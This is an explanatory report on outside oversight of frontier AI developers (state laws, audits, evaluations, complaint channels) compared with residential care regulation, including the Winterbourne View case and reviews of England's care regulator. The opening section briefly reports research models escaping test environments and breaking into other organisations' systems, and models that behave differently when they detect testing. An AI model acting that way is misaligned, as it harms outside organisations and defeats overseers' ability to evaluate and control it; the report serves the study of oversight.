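# External Audit and Complaint Channels for Private Frontier AI Developers

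## Why private organisations are checked from outside

External oversight of a private organisation lets people who do not run it learn how it behaves and act on what they learn. Banks, airlines and care homes are all subject to some form of it. Since 2025, several US states have begun extending it to frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the largest scale.

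Only a few private companies develop frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were the four participants in the pilot exercise behind the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Executives of the same four companies, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

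The argument for outside checks applies to private organisations generally. Diners can judge a meal and go elsewhere next time, which gives a restaurant a reason to cook well, but they cannot see the state of the kitchen, so public inspectors check it. Outside checks are needed more when people cannot easily leave, and more still when the only account of an organisation's conduct is its own. A frontier developer's customers can cancel a subscription, but a hospital whose network is breached in an AI-assisted attack may never have dealt with the developer, and so has no business to withdraw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that users, insurers, investors and policymakers all bear the consequences of systems they have little ability to scrutinise or contest.

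### What developers know and outsiders do not

Much of what matters about a model happens before anyone outside the developer sees it. A training run is the computation, often weeks or months long, in which a developer uses a large body of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. A model checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in the run. In reinforcement learning, a kind of training, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and the weights change to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

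A private developer holds the records that outsiders need to check its safety work. In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside organisations that would assess this work. Depending on the evaluation, they could receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and speak with the staff responsible, according to OpenAI's list in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Other outsiders lack this access, and even the assessors do not get everything. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messaging system and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people beyond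 those it has already approved.

Developers also have models that the public has never used. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 but held back, for months, another model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney) describes this as increasingly normal. Developers use such models internally, increasingly for AI research itself, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes outside oversight of that use as limited. California, New York and Illinois all tie a developer's public transparency report to deployment, which their statutes define as making a model available to a third party. A model used only inside the company triggers no such report, although large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment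 they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The gap in incident records made outside checks urgent in 2026. Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The most famous case was the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?*, in *Science*, credits the companies for disclosing this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified what happened. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Federal regulation is very light, and the companies decide when to report worrying behaviour, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted in September.

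The public mostly gets information that the developer has written itself. NPR found that companies often release a new model with a system card, a report that mentions evaluation results, but that details of how the company reached those results can be scant. According to Brundage and colleagues, readers can rarely establish from public material the precise conditions of a test, whether its results hold more generally, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. California's legislature took a similar but milder view in its 2025 law on frontier developers, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks (documents on how they assess and limit severe risks), but that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

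Publishing everything would not solve this. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so they want auditors to read the private material and publish conclusions. Partnership on AI objects in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws already lean towards private disclosure, which cannot build public trust on its own. For example, the Illinois statute exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so state officials may learn a good deal that residents do not.

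### Which companies the state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois were the first three states to put transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Illinois became the third when its governor signed its act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

All three use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning or other material modification. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need just over three years to do that many. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a small laboratory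 in a rich group can qualify.

The state laws differ slightly in whom they cover. California's law and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) cover anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits the words about intention, so it is less clear whether it covers a company partway through its first very large training run. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and accredited New York colleges to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but the amendment adopted California's revenue test instead,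 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York's definition of a frontier developer excludes firms that only use, host or build on somebody else's model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so it does not cover a bank that runs its help desk on a rented model.

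Size is an imperfect proxy for danger. California's legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks too. Outsiders also find it hard to check which developers exceed the threshold, because the exact count of computing operations is in the developer's own logs. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify them.

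### The channels

People often use the terms for several of the following channels interchangeably, especially "audit" and "evaluation". The channels differ in who acts, what that person is allowed to see and what can happen next.

| Channel | Who acts | On what information | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The organisation files; a public authority keeps the list | Names, addresses, owners and contacts that the organisation supplies | An entry on the list; a penalty for not filing, and in some sectors a criminal offence |
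| Licence | A public authority decides on an application | The application and whatever else the authority demands | Permission, conditions, refusal or later withdrawal |
| Accreditation | A competent body assesses an organisation against set standards | Documents, staff qualifications, samples of work | Formal recognition, which the body can take away |
| Inspection | Officials with legal powers visit the premises | What they see, the records they demand, the people they interview | A published report, orders to improve, prosecution |
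| Third-party audit | An outside body, usually under contract to the organisation | Non-public records, systems and interviews, set against a stated standard | An opinion, with departures from the standard and recommendations |
| Evaluation | Testers inside or outside the company | A model's responses to set questions and tasks | Findings that may influence a decision to release the model |
| Complaint handling | An affected person complains; the organisation, then perhaps an independent office, investigates | The complainant's account and the organisation's reply and files | An apology, a remedy, a recommendation or an order |
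| Whistleblowing | An insider reports | First-hand knowledge of the organisation's conduct | An inquiry, if the recipient opens one |

New York's amended act requires large frontier developers to register, but it does not license them. They may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and a state office will publish a list of those who have filed. A licensing body could refuse a developer whose models seem dangerous, but the act gives the office no ground to do so.

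Accreditation can apply to an organisation or to its auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for a programme to accredit AI auditors, overseen by an "auditor of auditors". This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants who audit US listed companies.

Unlike an inspector, who has a legal right to enter, an auditor examines a developer under a contract. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but the developer will still hire the auditor. Under New York's act, the state office receives documents but has no power to enter a developer's premises.

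An evaluation is narrower than an audit. Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and check its responses for capabilities such as hacking or misbehaviour such as lying. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to infer much from the results about a model outside the test settings. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave accordingly, a concern that the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has stated openly. Even so, Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce considers evaluations to be among the best evidence the industry has.

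Even a perfect evaluation of a model would not assess the company that develops it. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose that auditors examine computing hardware and how managers make safety decisions, as well as models. They also grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how much confidence the findings deserve given what the auditor could see, and they place the best current practice at the lowest level. The newest variant is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer for a period with access intended to be close to an employee's.

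People who complain about an organisation usually know the harm but can only guess at the cause. An ombudsman, an independent office that investigates such complaints and recommends or orders a remedy, can find out what caused it. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected danger or wrongdoing internally, to an authority or in public. Whistleblowers may know the exact cause, but they risk retaliation, meaning dismissal or other harm inflicted because of the report.

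The three state laws also let any member of the public report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. This is well short of complaint handling, because the state may review these reports but, unlike with developers' reports, doesn't have to, and the reporting provisions do not entitle the sender to an answer or a remedy.

Finding a problem does not ensure that it gets fixed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, argues that outside testers cannot change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She and her co-authors have also warned of capture, in which a company gains influence over the people who check it, and of rules that shield established firms from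 competitors. They say the industry's own proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights.

The checker's independence from the organisation also matters. In a first-party check, the organisation examines itself, as when a developer's own safety team tests a model. A second-party check comes from someone with a direct stake in the dealings, typically a customer vetting a supplier. A third-party check comes from a body independent of both. Real arrangements do not always fit one category. Goodfire, one of the four organisations working with OpenAI, will analyse models during training and publish its findings, but ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. That makes Goodfire partly a supplier as well. A third party can also be formally independent while the company decides how much time it gets. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates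 what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, according to NPR. A voluntary standard for evaluators lists twenty or more business days as often necessary for an independent evaluation.

### Residential care as a comparison

Residential care covers homes for people who need daily help because of age, illness or disability, and homes for children who live away from their families. Private operators run much of it, and residents depend on them for nearly everything, often with nowhere else to go. Care law has long included every channel in the table except model testing, so there is a record of how each one performs and fails.

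## The rules for privately run residential care

The UN General Assembly's *Guidelines for the Alternative Care of Children* (2009) are the main international text on residential care for children. They cover children living apart from their parents, in foster families or residential homes, and apply to both private and public providers. The General Assembly welcomed them as orientations for policy and practice and encouraged states to take them into account, but they are not legally binding. Still, a few of their paragraphs contain most of what national care laws spell out in detail.

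Paragraph 105 calls for a law requiring every care agency and facility to register with a competent authority and get its authorisation to operate. Those that fail to comply should face prosecution. The authority should regularly review each authorisation against standard criteria covering at least the facility's objectives, staffing, conditions of care and finances. Under paragraph 128, providers are accountable to a specific public authority, whose inspectors should make frequent visits, both scheduled and unannounced, to observe and talk to the staff and children.

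The guidelines also call for an independent monitor that children and parents can easily reach (paragraph 130). It should consult children in private, visit the places where they live and investigate alleged violations of their rights, whether or not anyone has complained. Under paragraph 99, children in care should have a "known, effective and impartial" mechanism for raising concerns about their treatment or placement. The process should include feedback to the child and further consultation after any changes, and the people running it should be trained to work with children.

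### Permission to run a care home in England

In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health care and adult social care, including homes for older and disabled adults. Ofsted, which also inspects schools, regulates children's homes.

Under the *Health and Social Care Act 2008*, anyone who carries on a "regulated activity" without registering with CQC commits an offence. Ministers list these activities in regulations, and the list includes providing accommodation together with nursing or personal care. A magistrates' court can punish the offence with a fine, a short prison term or both. In the Crown Court, the prison term can reach 12 months.

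Although the law calls it registration, CQC's approval works as a licence. CQC must grant an application if it is satisfied that the provider meets the legal requirements and will continue to meet them, and must otherwise refuse it. It cannot approve an unqualified provider even if the area is short of beds. It can attach conditions, such as a limit on the number of residents, and add to or change them later.

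Most companies that run care homes must also have a registered manager, a named individual who applies for, holds and can lose a certificate separately from the company. An applicant who knowingly makes a false statement on a material point commits an offence, as does anyone who sets out to deceive people into thinking that an unregistered home is registered. The public can inspect the register or ask for a copy, with some exceptions.

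### Fundamental standards, complaints and candour

The same Act requires ministers to make regulations that prevent avoidable harm to people receiving care, and it counts harm as avoidable unless the provider cannot reasonably avoid it. The resulting requirements are in *The Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014*. City of York Council's *Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014 (Part 3)* explains that regulations 8 to 20A are known as the fundamental standards. CQC's *Regulations for service providers and managers* describes them as standards below which care must never fall. They cover matters such as dignity, consent, safe treatment, protection from abuse, food and drink, staffing and the state of the building.

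Regulation 16 requires a provider to investigate every complaint it receives and take necessary and proportionate action on any failure that comes to light. The provider must also run an accessible system for identifying, recording, handling and answering complaints from residents and other people. If CQC asks, the provider must supply a summary of complaints, its responses and related correspondence. A breach of any of these duties risks regulatory action. CQC notes in its guidance that it can also prosecute a provider for failing to supply the requested information, but the other breaches are not offences under regulation 16.

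Regulation 20 sets out the duty of candour, which applies whether or not anyone complains. In a private care home, the duty arises when an unintended or unexpected incident appears, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, to have caused death or certain serious harms. These include a shortened life expectancy, and pain or psychological harm lasting at least 28 days. It also arises when a resident needs treatment to prevent death or such harm.

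The provider must then do several things:

1. Tell the resident, or someone acting lawfully for them, in person and as soon as reasonably practicable.
2. Give a true account of everything it knows about the incident at that point.
3. Explain what further enquiries it will make, and apologise.
4. Follow up in writing, with the results of those enquiries, and keep a record of the correspondence.

A provider that fails to notify the person properly commits an offence. With a candid account of what happened, relatives can decide whether to complain, sue or move the resident elsewhere. Separate regulations require the provider to report deaths, serious injuries and allegations of abuse to CQC, which can look for patterns across many homes.

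### Inspection and sanctions

The 2008 Act allows CQC inspectors to enter any premises where a regulated activity takes place, except a resident's own private home. They can copy or remove records, including personal and medical ones, and check the operation of any computer that holds them. They can privately interview managers, staff and any resident who agrees. If an inspector who is a doctor or nurse has reason to believe that a resident is not getting proper care, they may examine the resident in private, but must first get the resident's consent if the resident is capable of giving it. Obstructing any of this without a reasonable excuse is an offence, punishable by a fine.

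CQC must send its report to the provider without delay and publish it. It also reviews providers' performance against quality indicators it devises, and publishes the assessments. Most care homes therefore have a public rating, which they must display.

When CQC finds a breach, its options depend on which rule the provider broke. CQC's *Offences* lists several regulations, such as those on the fitness of directors and the requirements for registered managers, that CQC enforces through regulatory action other than prosecution. CQC can prosecute breaches of the regulations on safe care, abuse and nutrition, broadly where the breach exposes someone to avoidable harm or a significant risk of it. *How we use our enforcement powers* explains that CQC uses civil powers to enforce the standards where a breach is not a crime.

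The mildest formal sanction is a warning notice. It states the conduct and the requirement at issue and, if the failure is continuing, sets a deadline. If the provider meets the deadline, CQC can no longer use the failure up to that date as grounds to cancel or suspend the registration or change its conditions, and nobody can prosecute the provider for it. A provider has no right to appeal a warning notice.

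CQC can also impose conditions, such as barring a home from taking new residents until it has enough staff. It can suspend a registration for a set period, and a provider that keeps operating while suspended commits an offence. It can also cancel a registration on broad grounds, including a relevant criminal conviction, refusing to provide information that CQC has required, and running the service in breach of the rules now or at any time in the past.

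Cancellation usually goes through these steps:

1. CQC sends a notice of proposal with its reasons.
2. The provider has 28 days to dispute the proposal in writing.
3. If CQC goes ahead, it sends a notice of decision that explains the right of appeal.
4. The provider has another 28 days to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent judicial body, which can confirm the decision or set it aside.

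The cancellation takes effect only once the deadline to appeal passes or the appeal ends, so a home can stay open while it appeals.

*Eagle Care Services Limited v Care Quality Commission*, a tribunal judgment, shows the timetable in practice. In a proposal dated 16 June 2025, CQC proposed to cancel a care company's registration on the ground that the service had been dormant for over a year. CQC received the company's objections on 15 July and issued its decision two days later, after its National Representations Team had reviewed them. The reviewers were independent of the original decision but worked for CQC, so the tribunal was the company's first chance to put its case to another body.

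In urgent cases, CQC can ask a magistrate to cancel a registration immediately if residents face a serious risk to life, health or well-being. The magistrate may do so without the provider being warned. CQC can suspend a registration or change its conditions at once without a magistrate, provided it has reasonable cause to believe that someone will or may otherwise face a risk of harm. In both cases, CQC does not invite written representations beforehand, so the provider can only appeal afterwards.

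The Care Quality Commission (CQC) says it normally cancels a provider's registration after considerable efforts to get the provider to improve. When a care home closes, its residents need another home, so a regulator has the most reason to avoid using its most powerful sanction.

### Children's homes and the monthly visitor

Ofsted regulates children's homes in England under a similar structure. The provider and the manager must both register, and running a home without registration is an offence. Ofsted normally inspects homes at least once a year, usually without notice. Like CQC, it can apply to a magistrate to cancel a registration immediately on the ground of serious risk.

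*The Children's Homes (England) Regulations 2015* set nine quality standards on matters such as education, health, protection and children's views. A home must review its quality of care at least every six months and send Ofsted the report within 28 days. It must notify Ofsted without delay of a child's death, an allegation of abuse against the home or its staff, suspected sexual exploitation or any other incident it considers serious.

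The home must also have a complaints procedure. Anyone who is the subject of a complaint must stay out of the investigation, except at an informal first stage, and the home must ensure that no child suffers reprisals for complaining.

Between inspections, an independent person visits each home at least once a month. People in the sector call them the regulation 44 visitor, after the rule that requires the visits. Visits may be unannounced. The home must help the visitor inspect the premises and records and privately interview any children, parents, relatives and staff who agree. The visitor may not see a child's own case records unless the child consents and so does the placing authority, which is usually the council that looks after the child.

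After each visit, the visitor writes a report giving an opinion on whether the home keeps children safe and whether its conduct promotes their well-being. The report goes to Ofsted, the home's provider and manager, and the authorities that placed the children. The council for the area where the home is located gets a copy if it asks. The home therefore cannot keep a critical report to itself, even though it employs or pays the visitor.

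However, the visitor can only make recommendations. The visitor may set a deadline in the report, but the home only has to consider by then whether to act. Any pressure to act comes through Ofsted. Wirral Council's *Children's Homes Regulation 44 Visits Guidance and Procedures* says that Ofsted reads the reports to prepare for its next inspection and to decide whether to act sooner. If a home fails to send in a report, inspectors will follow this up and may lower their judgement of the home's leadership and management.

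The provider appoints the visitor and pays for the visits. It may not choose anyone with a financial interest in the home, anyone who commissions or funds its services, or anyone involved in preparing a resident child's care plan. A private provider may not normally choose its own paid employee either, but it may if that employee's only job is to scrutinise homes.

Other connections, such as a past friendship with the manager, disqualify a visitor only if the provider thinks they cast doubt on the visitor's impartiality. Visitors also declare conflicts of interest to the provider, which must then cancel the visit and appoint someone else. A conflict that comes to light after a visit must go in the report, where Ofsted will see it. Otherwise, the rules leave much of the judgement about independence to the provider being inspected.

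The role may not last in its present form. In 2022, an independent review of children's social care recommended replacing it with professional advocates for children, provided unless the child opts out. While the government was considering the proposal, NYAS, a youth advocacy charity, responded with a history of the role.

### Complaints that the home does not resolve

CQC and Ofsted decide whether a home meets its standards. They welcome reports of bad care, which may prompt an inspection, but they do not generally settle an individual's dispute with a home. A woman who thinks a care home overcharged her mother and ignored her mother's falls could help CQC build a case against the home and still get no refund or apology.

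The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, whose powers come from the Local Government Act 1974, investigates councils and, since 2010, adult care providers, including private homes whose residents pay their own fees. Complaining to the ombudsman is free, but people are normally expected to complain to the home first and to approach the ombudsman within 12 months of learning of the problem. Its investigators can require documents and witnesses much as the High Court can.

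If the ombudsman finds that a fault caused injustice, it can recommend an apology, a refund, a payment for distress or a change in how the home works. It cannot order a home to comply, fine or close it, discipline staff or decide whether the home was legally negligent. If a private provider rejects a recommendation, the ombudsman can require it to publish a notice of the adverse findings. If the provider refuses, the ombudsman can publish the notice itself and recover the cost. The ombudsman also shares its decisions with CQC, which can enforce the standards.

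A child in a private home usually complains by a different route, because councils place most of these children and remain responsible for them. Complaints about the council's part in a child's care go through a three-stage statutory procedure, and an independent person takes part in the investigation at the second stage. The ombudsman can then investigate the council, including the care it bought from the private home.

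This division of labour means residents have to work out which body does what. But it lets the regulator ration its inspections according to risk, while the ombudsman can deal with a single complaint that reveals no wider danger.

### American ombudsmen who visit residents

In the United States, "ombudsman" means something closer to an advocate, whereas the English ombudsman stays neutral until it reaches a finding. The federal Older Americans Act requires every state that takes its funding to run a long-term care ombudsman programme for nursing homes and similar facilities. The programme's staff and trained volunteers visit residents as well as answering calls, and they try to resolve complaints to the resident's satisfaction.

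States must guarantee these ombudsmen private and unimpeded access to facilities and residents. To see a resident's records, an ombudsman needs the consent of the resident or the resident's legal representative. Exceptions apply when the resident cannot consent and has no representative, or when the representative refuses access but seems not to be acting in the resident's interests.

An ombudsman may not reveal who complained, or whom the complaint concerns, without that person's permission or a court order. Federal rules apply this even to suspected abuse, with narrow exceptions, so a state law that requires other professionals to report abuse does not automatically bind an ombudsman. A resident who fears the night staff can therefore talk to an ombudsman without setting off an investigation she does not want. But an ombudsman who learns of a danger to other residents may have to find a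 way to raise it without identifying the resident who reported it.

With the resident's consent, the programme can refer a case to the state agency that inspects the home. It cannot fine a home or withdraw its licence. States must make it unlawful to interfere with an ombudsman's work or to retaliate against people who cooperate.

### Australia's single system

Australia brought most of these functions together in its Aged Care Act 2024, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Organisations must register with the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission to deliver government-funded aged care. Registration normally lasts three years, and a residential care provider must pass an audit against the national quality standards to renew it. English registration has no expiry date, so CQC has to find a reason to end it.

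The Act created a Complaints Commissioner, who works inside the regulator. This makes it easier for a complaint to lead to enforcement than under the English arrangement, but it also means that complaints about the regulator itself have to go to the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

Providers must report eight kinds of serious incident, including unreasonable force, neglect, unexpected death and improper use of restraints. They must report the most serious incidents within 24 hours and the rest within 30 days. The regulator can seek civil penalties, suspend or revoke a provider's registration, and ban individuals from working in aged care.

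The Act also protects whistleblowers, and it defines them more broadly than employment law usually does. Staff, residents, relatives and volunteers all qualify if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the Act. They can report anonymously to the regulator, the government department, the provider, an aged care worker, the police or an independent advocate. The law shields them from legal liability for the report, restricts disclosure of their identity and penalises anyone who victimises them.

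### Private accreditation

Governments sometimes rely on private bodies to check care providers. In the United States, a psychiatric residential treatment facility provides inpatient psychiatric care to people under 21 outside a hospital. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for this care only if the facility is accredited by the Joint Commission, one of two other named organisations or a comparable body that the state recognises. An unaccredited facility may still be legal, but it loses a major source of income.

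Besides being accredited, the facility must meet federal standards on restraint and seclusion, and must report any death, serious injury or suicide attempt to the state by the end of the next business day. The facility pays the accreditor's fees, much as an English children's home pays its visitor. Some residential programmes for foster children must also hold both a state licence and private accreditation before the federal government will help pay for longer stays.

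| Function | Rule | Who acts | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate a home for adults (England) | *Health and Social Care Act 2008*, sections 10 to 12 | CQC | Fine or up to 12 months in prison for operating unregistered |
| Inspection (England) | Same Act, sections 60 to 64 | CQC inspectors | Published report; fine for obstruction |
| Fundamental standards (England) | 2014 regulations 8 to 20A | CQC | Warning, conditions, suspension, cancellation; prosecution for some breaches |
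| Candour (England) | 2014 regulation 20 | The provider | Prosecution for failing to notify |
| Monthly visit to a children's home (England) | 2015 regulations 43 and 44 | Visitor appointed by the provider | None directly; Ofsted can act on the report |
| Unresolved complaint (England) | Local Government Act 1974 | Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman | Recommendation; public notice of adverse findings |
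| Advocacy for residents (US) | Older Americans Act | State long-term care ombudsman | None directly; referral to the state inspection agency |
| Registration and incident reports (Australia) | Aged Care Act 2024 | Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission | Civil penalties, suspension, revocation, bans |
| Whistleblower protection (Australia) | Aged Care Act 2024 | Anyone with reasonable grounds for suspicion | Penalties for victimisation |
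| Accreditation of youth psychiatric facilities (US) | Federal Medicaid rules | Private accreditor | Loss of Medicaid payment |

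## How well the residential care rules have worked

Most of the evidence on care regulation comes from inquiries into scandals and official reviews of the regulators. It shows where channels failed, but it is a poor guide to how often they work, because nobody commissions an inquiry when a home resolves a complaint quickly.

### Winterbourne View

Winterbourne View was a private hospital near Bristol for up to 24 adults with learning disabilities and autism. Its owner, Castlebeck, charged an average of £3,500 a week per patient, mostly to the National Health Service (NHS). Most patients were detained under the Mental Health Act and could not simply leave. CQC regulated the hospital under the same 2008 Act as care homes.

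In 2011 the BBC broadcast a film of staff abusing patients at Winterbourne View Hospital. The local safeguarding board then commissioned a serious case review, an inquiry into how the responsible organisations had handled the case. Flynn (2012) reconstructed events almost day by day in the review, *Winterbourne View Hospital*.

Terry Bryan, a senior nurse at the hospital, emailed its acting manager on 11 October 2010 under the subject line "I've had enough". He named staff who were aggressive towards patients and described several incidents. One patient had cut her forearm at 10 p.m. and got no treatment until the next day, when she needed 19 stitches. Two staff had restrained another patient even though she had dropped to the floor and was lying still.

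Castlebeck managers responsible for the hospital saw the email, but neither they nor the hospital dealt with it. The acting manager did tell South Gloucestershire Council, whose safeguarding team looks into suspected abuse of vulnerable adults, and forwarded the email on 28 October. The team replied the next day that it "certainly can't be ignored" and asked a series of questions. Two weeks later the team was struggling to reach the manager to arrange a meeting. On 18 November it learned that Bryan had left the hospital. On 29 November, seven weeks after Bryan wrote the email, the council passed it to CQC's inspector.

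Bryan also wrote to CQC himself on 6 December. When he phoned on 31 December to follow up, the call centre told him that the inspector had his complaint. CQC later admitted that it never responded because it assumed Castlebeck or the council was doing so. The council believed that the acting manager was dealing with the matter, which left the complaint with the organisation it was about.

In January 2011 CQC published its annual statement on the hospital's treatment of detained patients. CQC was "pleased to note" that the quality of care was still good and that staff were enthusiastic and caring.

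By then the BBC was investigating. A newly qualified nurse, encouraged by Bryan, met its journalists that month and told them which staff were abusing which patients. She had also phoned CQC about the abuse in October, according to the review's chronology, although CQC has no record of the call. A BBC reporter then got a job as a support worker and spent five weeks secretly filming colleagues bullying and assaulting patients.

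The council received a copy of the BBC's letter to Castlebeck on 12 May 2011 and held an urgent meeting the next day. Castlebeck suspended the staff involved, and the police opened an investigation. The BBC broadcast the film on 31 May, and the hospital closed on 24 June. The authorities could have acted as quickly on Bryan's email, which the council had held for more than six months without any comparable response.

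Bryan's email was far from the only warning. Most of the channels that English law provides were in place at Winterbourne View, and Flynn found fault with nearly all of them:

| Channel | What happened at Winterbourne View |
|---|---|
| Registration | CQC registered the hospital under the new Act in October 2010 without conditions. The registered manager had moved on, but her name stayed on the register because she had filled in the wrong form. |
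| Complaints to the hospital | Patients complained in writing, with no sign that anyone dealt with it. When one family reported abuse, the manager replied that their son would say "anything" to get home. |
| Safeguarding alerts | The council received 40 between January 2008 and May 2011 and handled each as a separate case. |
| Police | Officers had 29 contacts with the hospital. Nine concerned staff harming patients, and one led to a prosecution, after a colleague witnessed the assault. The force accepts that it may have relied too much on the hospital's account. |
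| Incident reports to the regulator | CQC and its predecessors did not follow up on the outcomes. |
| Official visits to detained patients | A visiting commissioner asked Castlebeck to respond to evidence of harmful restraint. It did not. |
| Checks by the buyer | NHS bodies bought places one at a time, mostly on Castlebeck's own contract, and were largely unaware of events there. |
| Hospital emergency departments | Patients attended 78 times. No system told the doctors about earlier visits. |

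The 40 alerts in 41 months, about one a month, came from a hospital with 24 beds. Any one of them might have had an innocent explanation, especially as some patients did injure themselves or attack others. The full set was much harder to explain away, but nobody had all of it. Flynn concluded that the council and CQC might have recognised how serious the situation was if both had known about the restraints, complaints, police visits and escapes.

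The review also found that Castlebeck's policies were impressive on paper, so an inspector who mainly checked whether a provider had the right procedures would have found them. In its letter, the BBC alleged that staff had written records to deceive senior managers and CQC.

Community Care, a trade publication, noted that the review criticized Castlebeck most harshly. But the review also judged that light-touch regulation had failed, and it called for frequent, thorough and unannounced inspections of such hospitals. That recommendation is a reasonable conclusion to draw from one disaster, but a single case is weaker evidence than a comparison between hospitals with different inspection regimes.

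### England's regulator in 2024

CQC's early inspectors were generalists who mostly checked whether providers complied with the standards. In 2013, after a series of critical reports, CQC switched to larger, more expert teams and began rating providers. It reorganised again in 2023, when it mixed inspectors from different sectors in local teams and introduced new computer systems and a single assessment framework for every kind of provider.

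The government commissioned Penny Dash to review the results. Dash's (2024) *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* drew on conversations with about 300 people, more than 125 emails from CQC staff and CQC's own data. Its figures cover all of CQC's work, including hospitals and family doctors, though more than half of the organisations CQC regulates provide social care.

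| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and assessments in a year | About 15,800 (2019–20) | 6,700 (2023–24) |
| Time to re-inspect after a rating of "inadequate" | 87 days (2015) | 136 days (2024) |
| Time to re-inspect after "requires improvement" | 142 days (2015) | 360 days (2024) |
| Share of pending registration applications over 10 weeks old | 22% (end of 2022–23) | 54% (end of 2023–24) |

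Inspections also became narrower. About 90% were comprehensive between 2015 and 2019, but fewer than half were in 2023. In July 2024, ratings were 3.9 years old on average, and the oldest in social care dated from February 2016. CQC had never rated about 19% of the locations it had the power to inspect.

The pandemic explains part of the fall, because CQC paused routine inspections in March 2020. But the numbers were still low more than two years after England lifted its restrictions. Dash attributes some of this to the introduction of the new framework, and staff told her that uploading evidence to the new computer system took so long that they could not inspect as often as before.

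Old ratings can be too high or too low. A home may have got worse since an inspector rated it good, and the public wouldn't know. Other homes may have fixed their problems but still have a poor rating, and providers told Dash that councils and banks then refuse to deal with them. CQC also sometimes based an overall rating on inspections several years apart, which Dash thought could not be credible.

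The evidence on inspectors' expertise is mostly testimony. Dash's interim report relayed accounts of inspectors who remarked, while visiting care homes, that they had never seen anyone with dementia before, and of others who had never been in a hospital. These accounts are second-hand, and providers have reasons to disparage inspectors, but senior people inside CQC described the same loss of expertise. Large care companies also complained that their worst homes sometimes got better ratings than their best ones, which doesn't obviously serve their own interests.

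The safeguarding problem seen at Winterbourne View also persisted. Callers hung up on almost a third of safeguarding calls before CQC answered, although the average wait was only about seven minutes. When CQC referred a concern to the local council, changes to CQC's computer system meant that the referral might lack the information the council needed to act.

Staff representatives, trade unions, professional advisers and some executives told Dash that they had raised concerns about the changes with CQC's leaders and felt ignored. She acknowledged that any reorganisation meets resistance, but found the scale and consistency of the comments striking.

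The Health Secretary, Streeting (2024), said the interim findings had led him to conclude that CQC was "not fit for purpose". Mike Richards carried out a second review and called its conclusions entirely in line with Dash's (CQC, 2024).

CQC accepted the main recommendations of both reviews in October 2024. It promised to appoint at least three chief inspectors, for hospitals, primary care and adult social care, so that sector experts would again be in charge. CQC's *Management response to the recommendations Final DASH report* (2024) went to its board for approval the following month. An unpublished business plan set a target of 16,000 assessments in 2024–25, slightly above the total for 2019–20. These plans do not show that inspection has recovered.

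### Late investigations in American nursing homes

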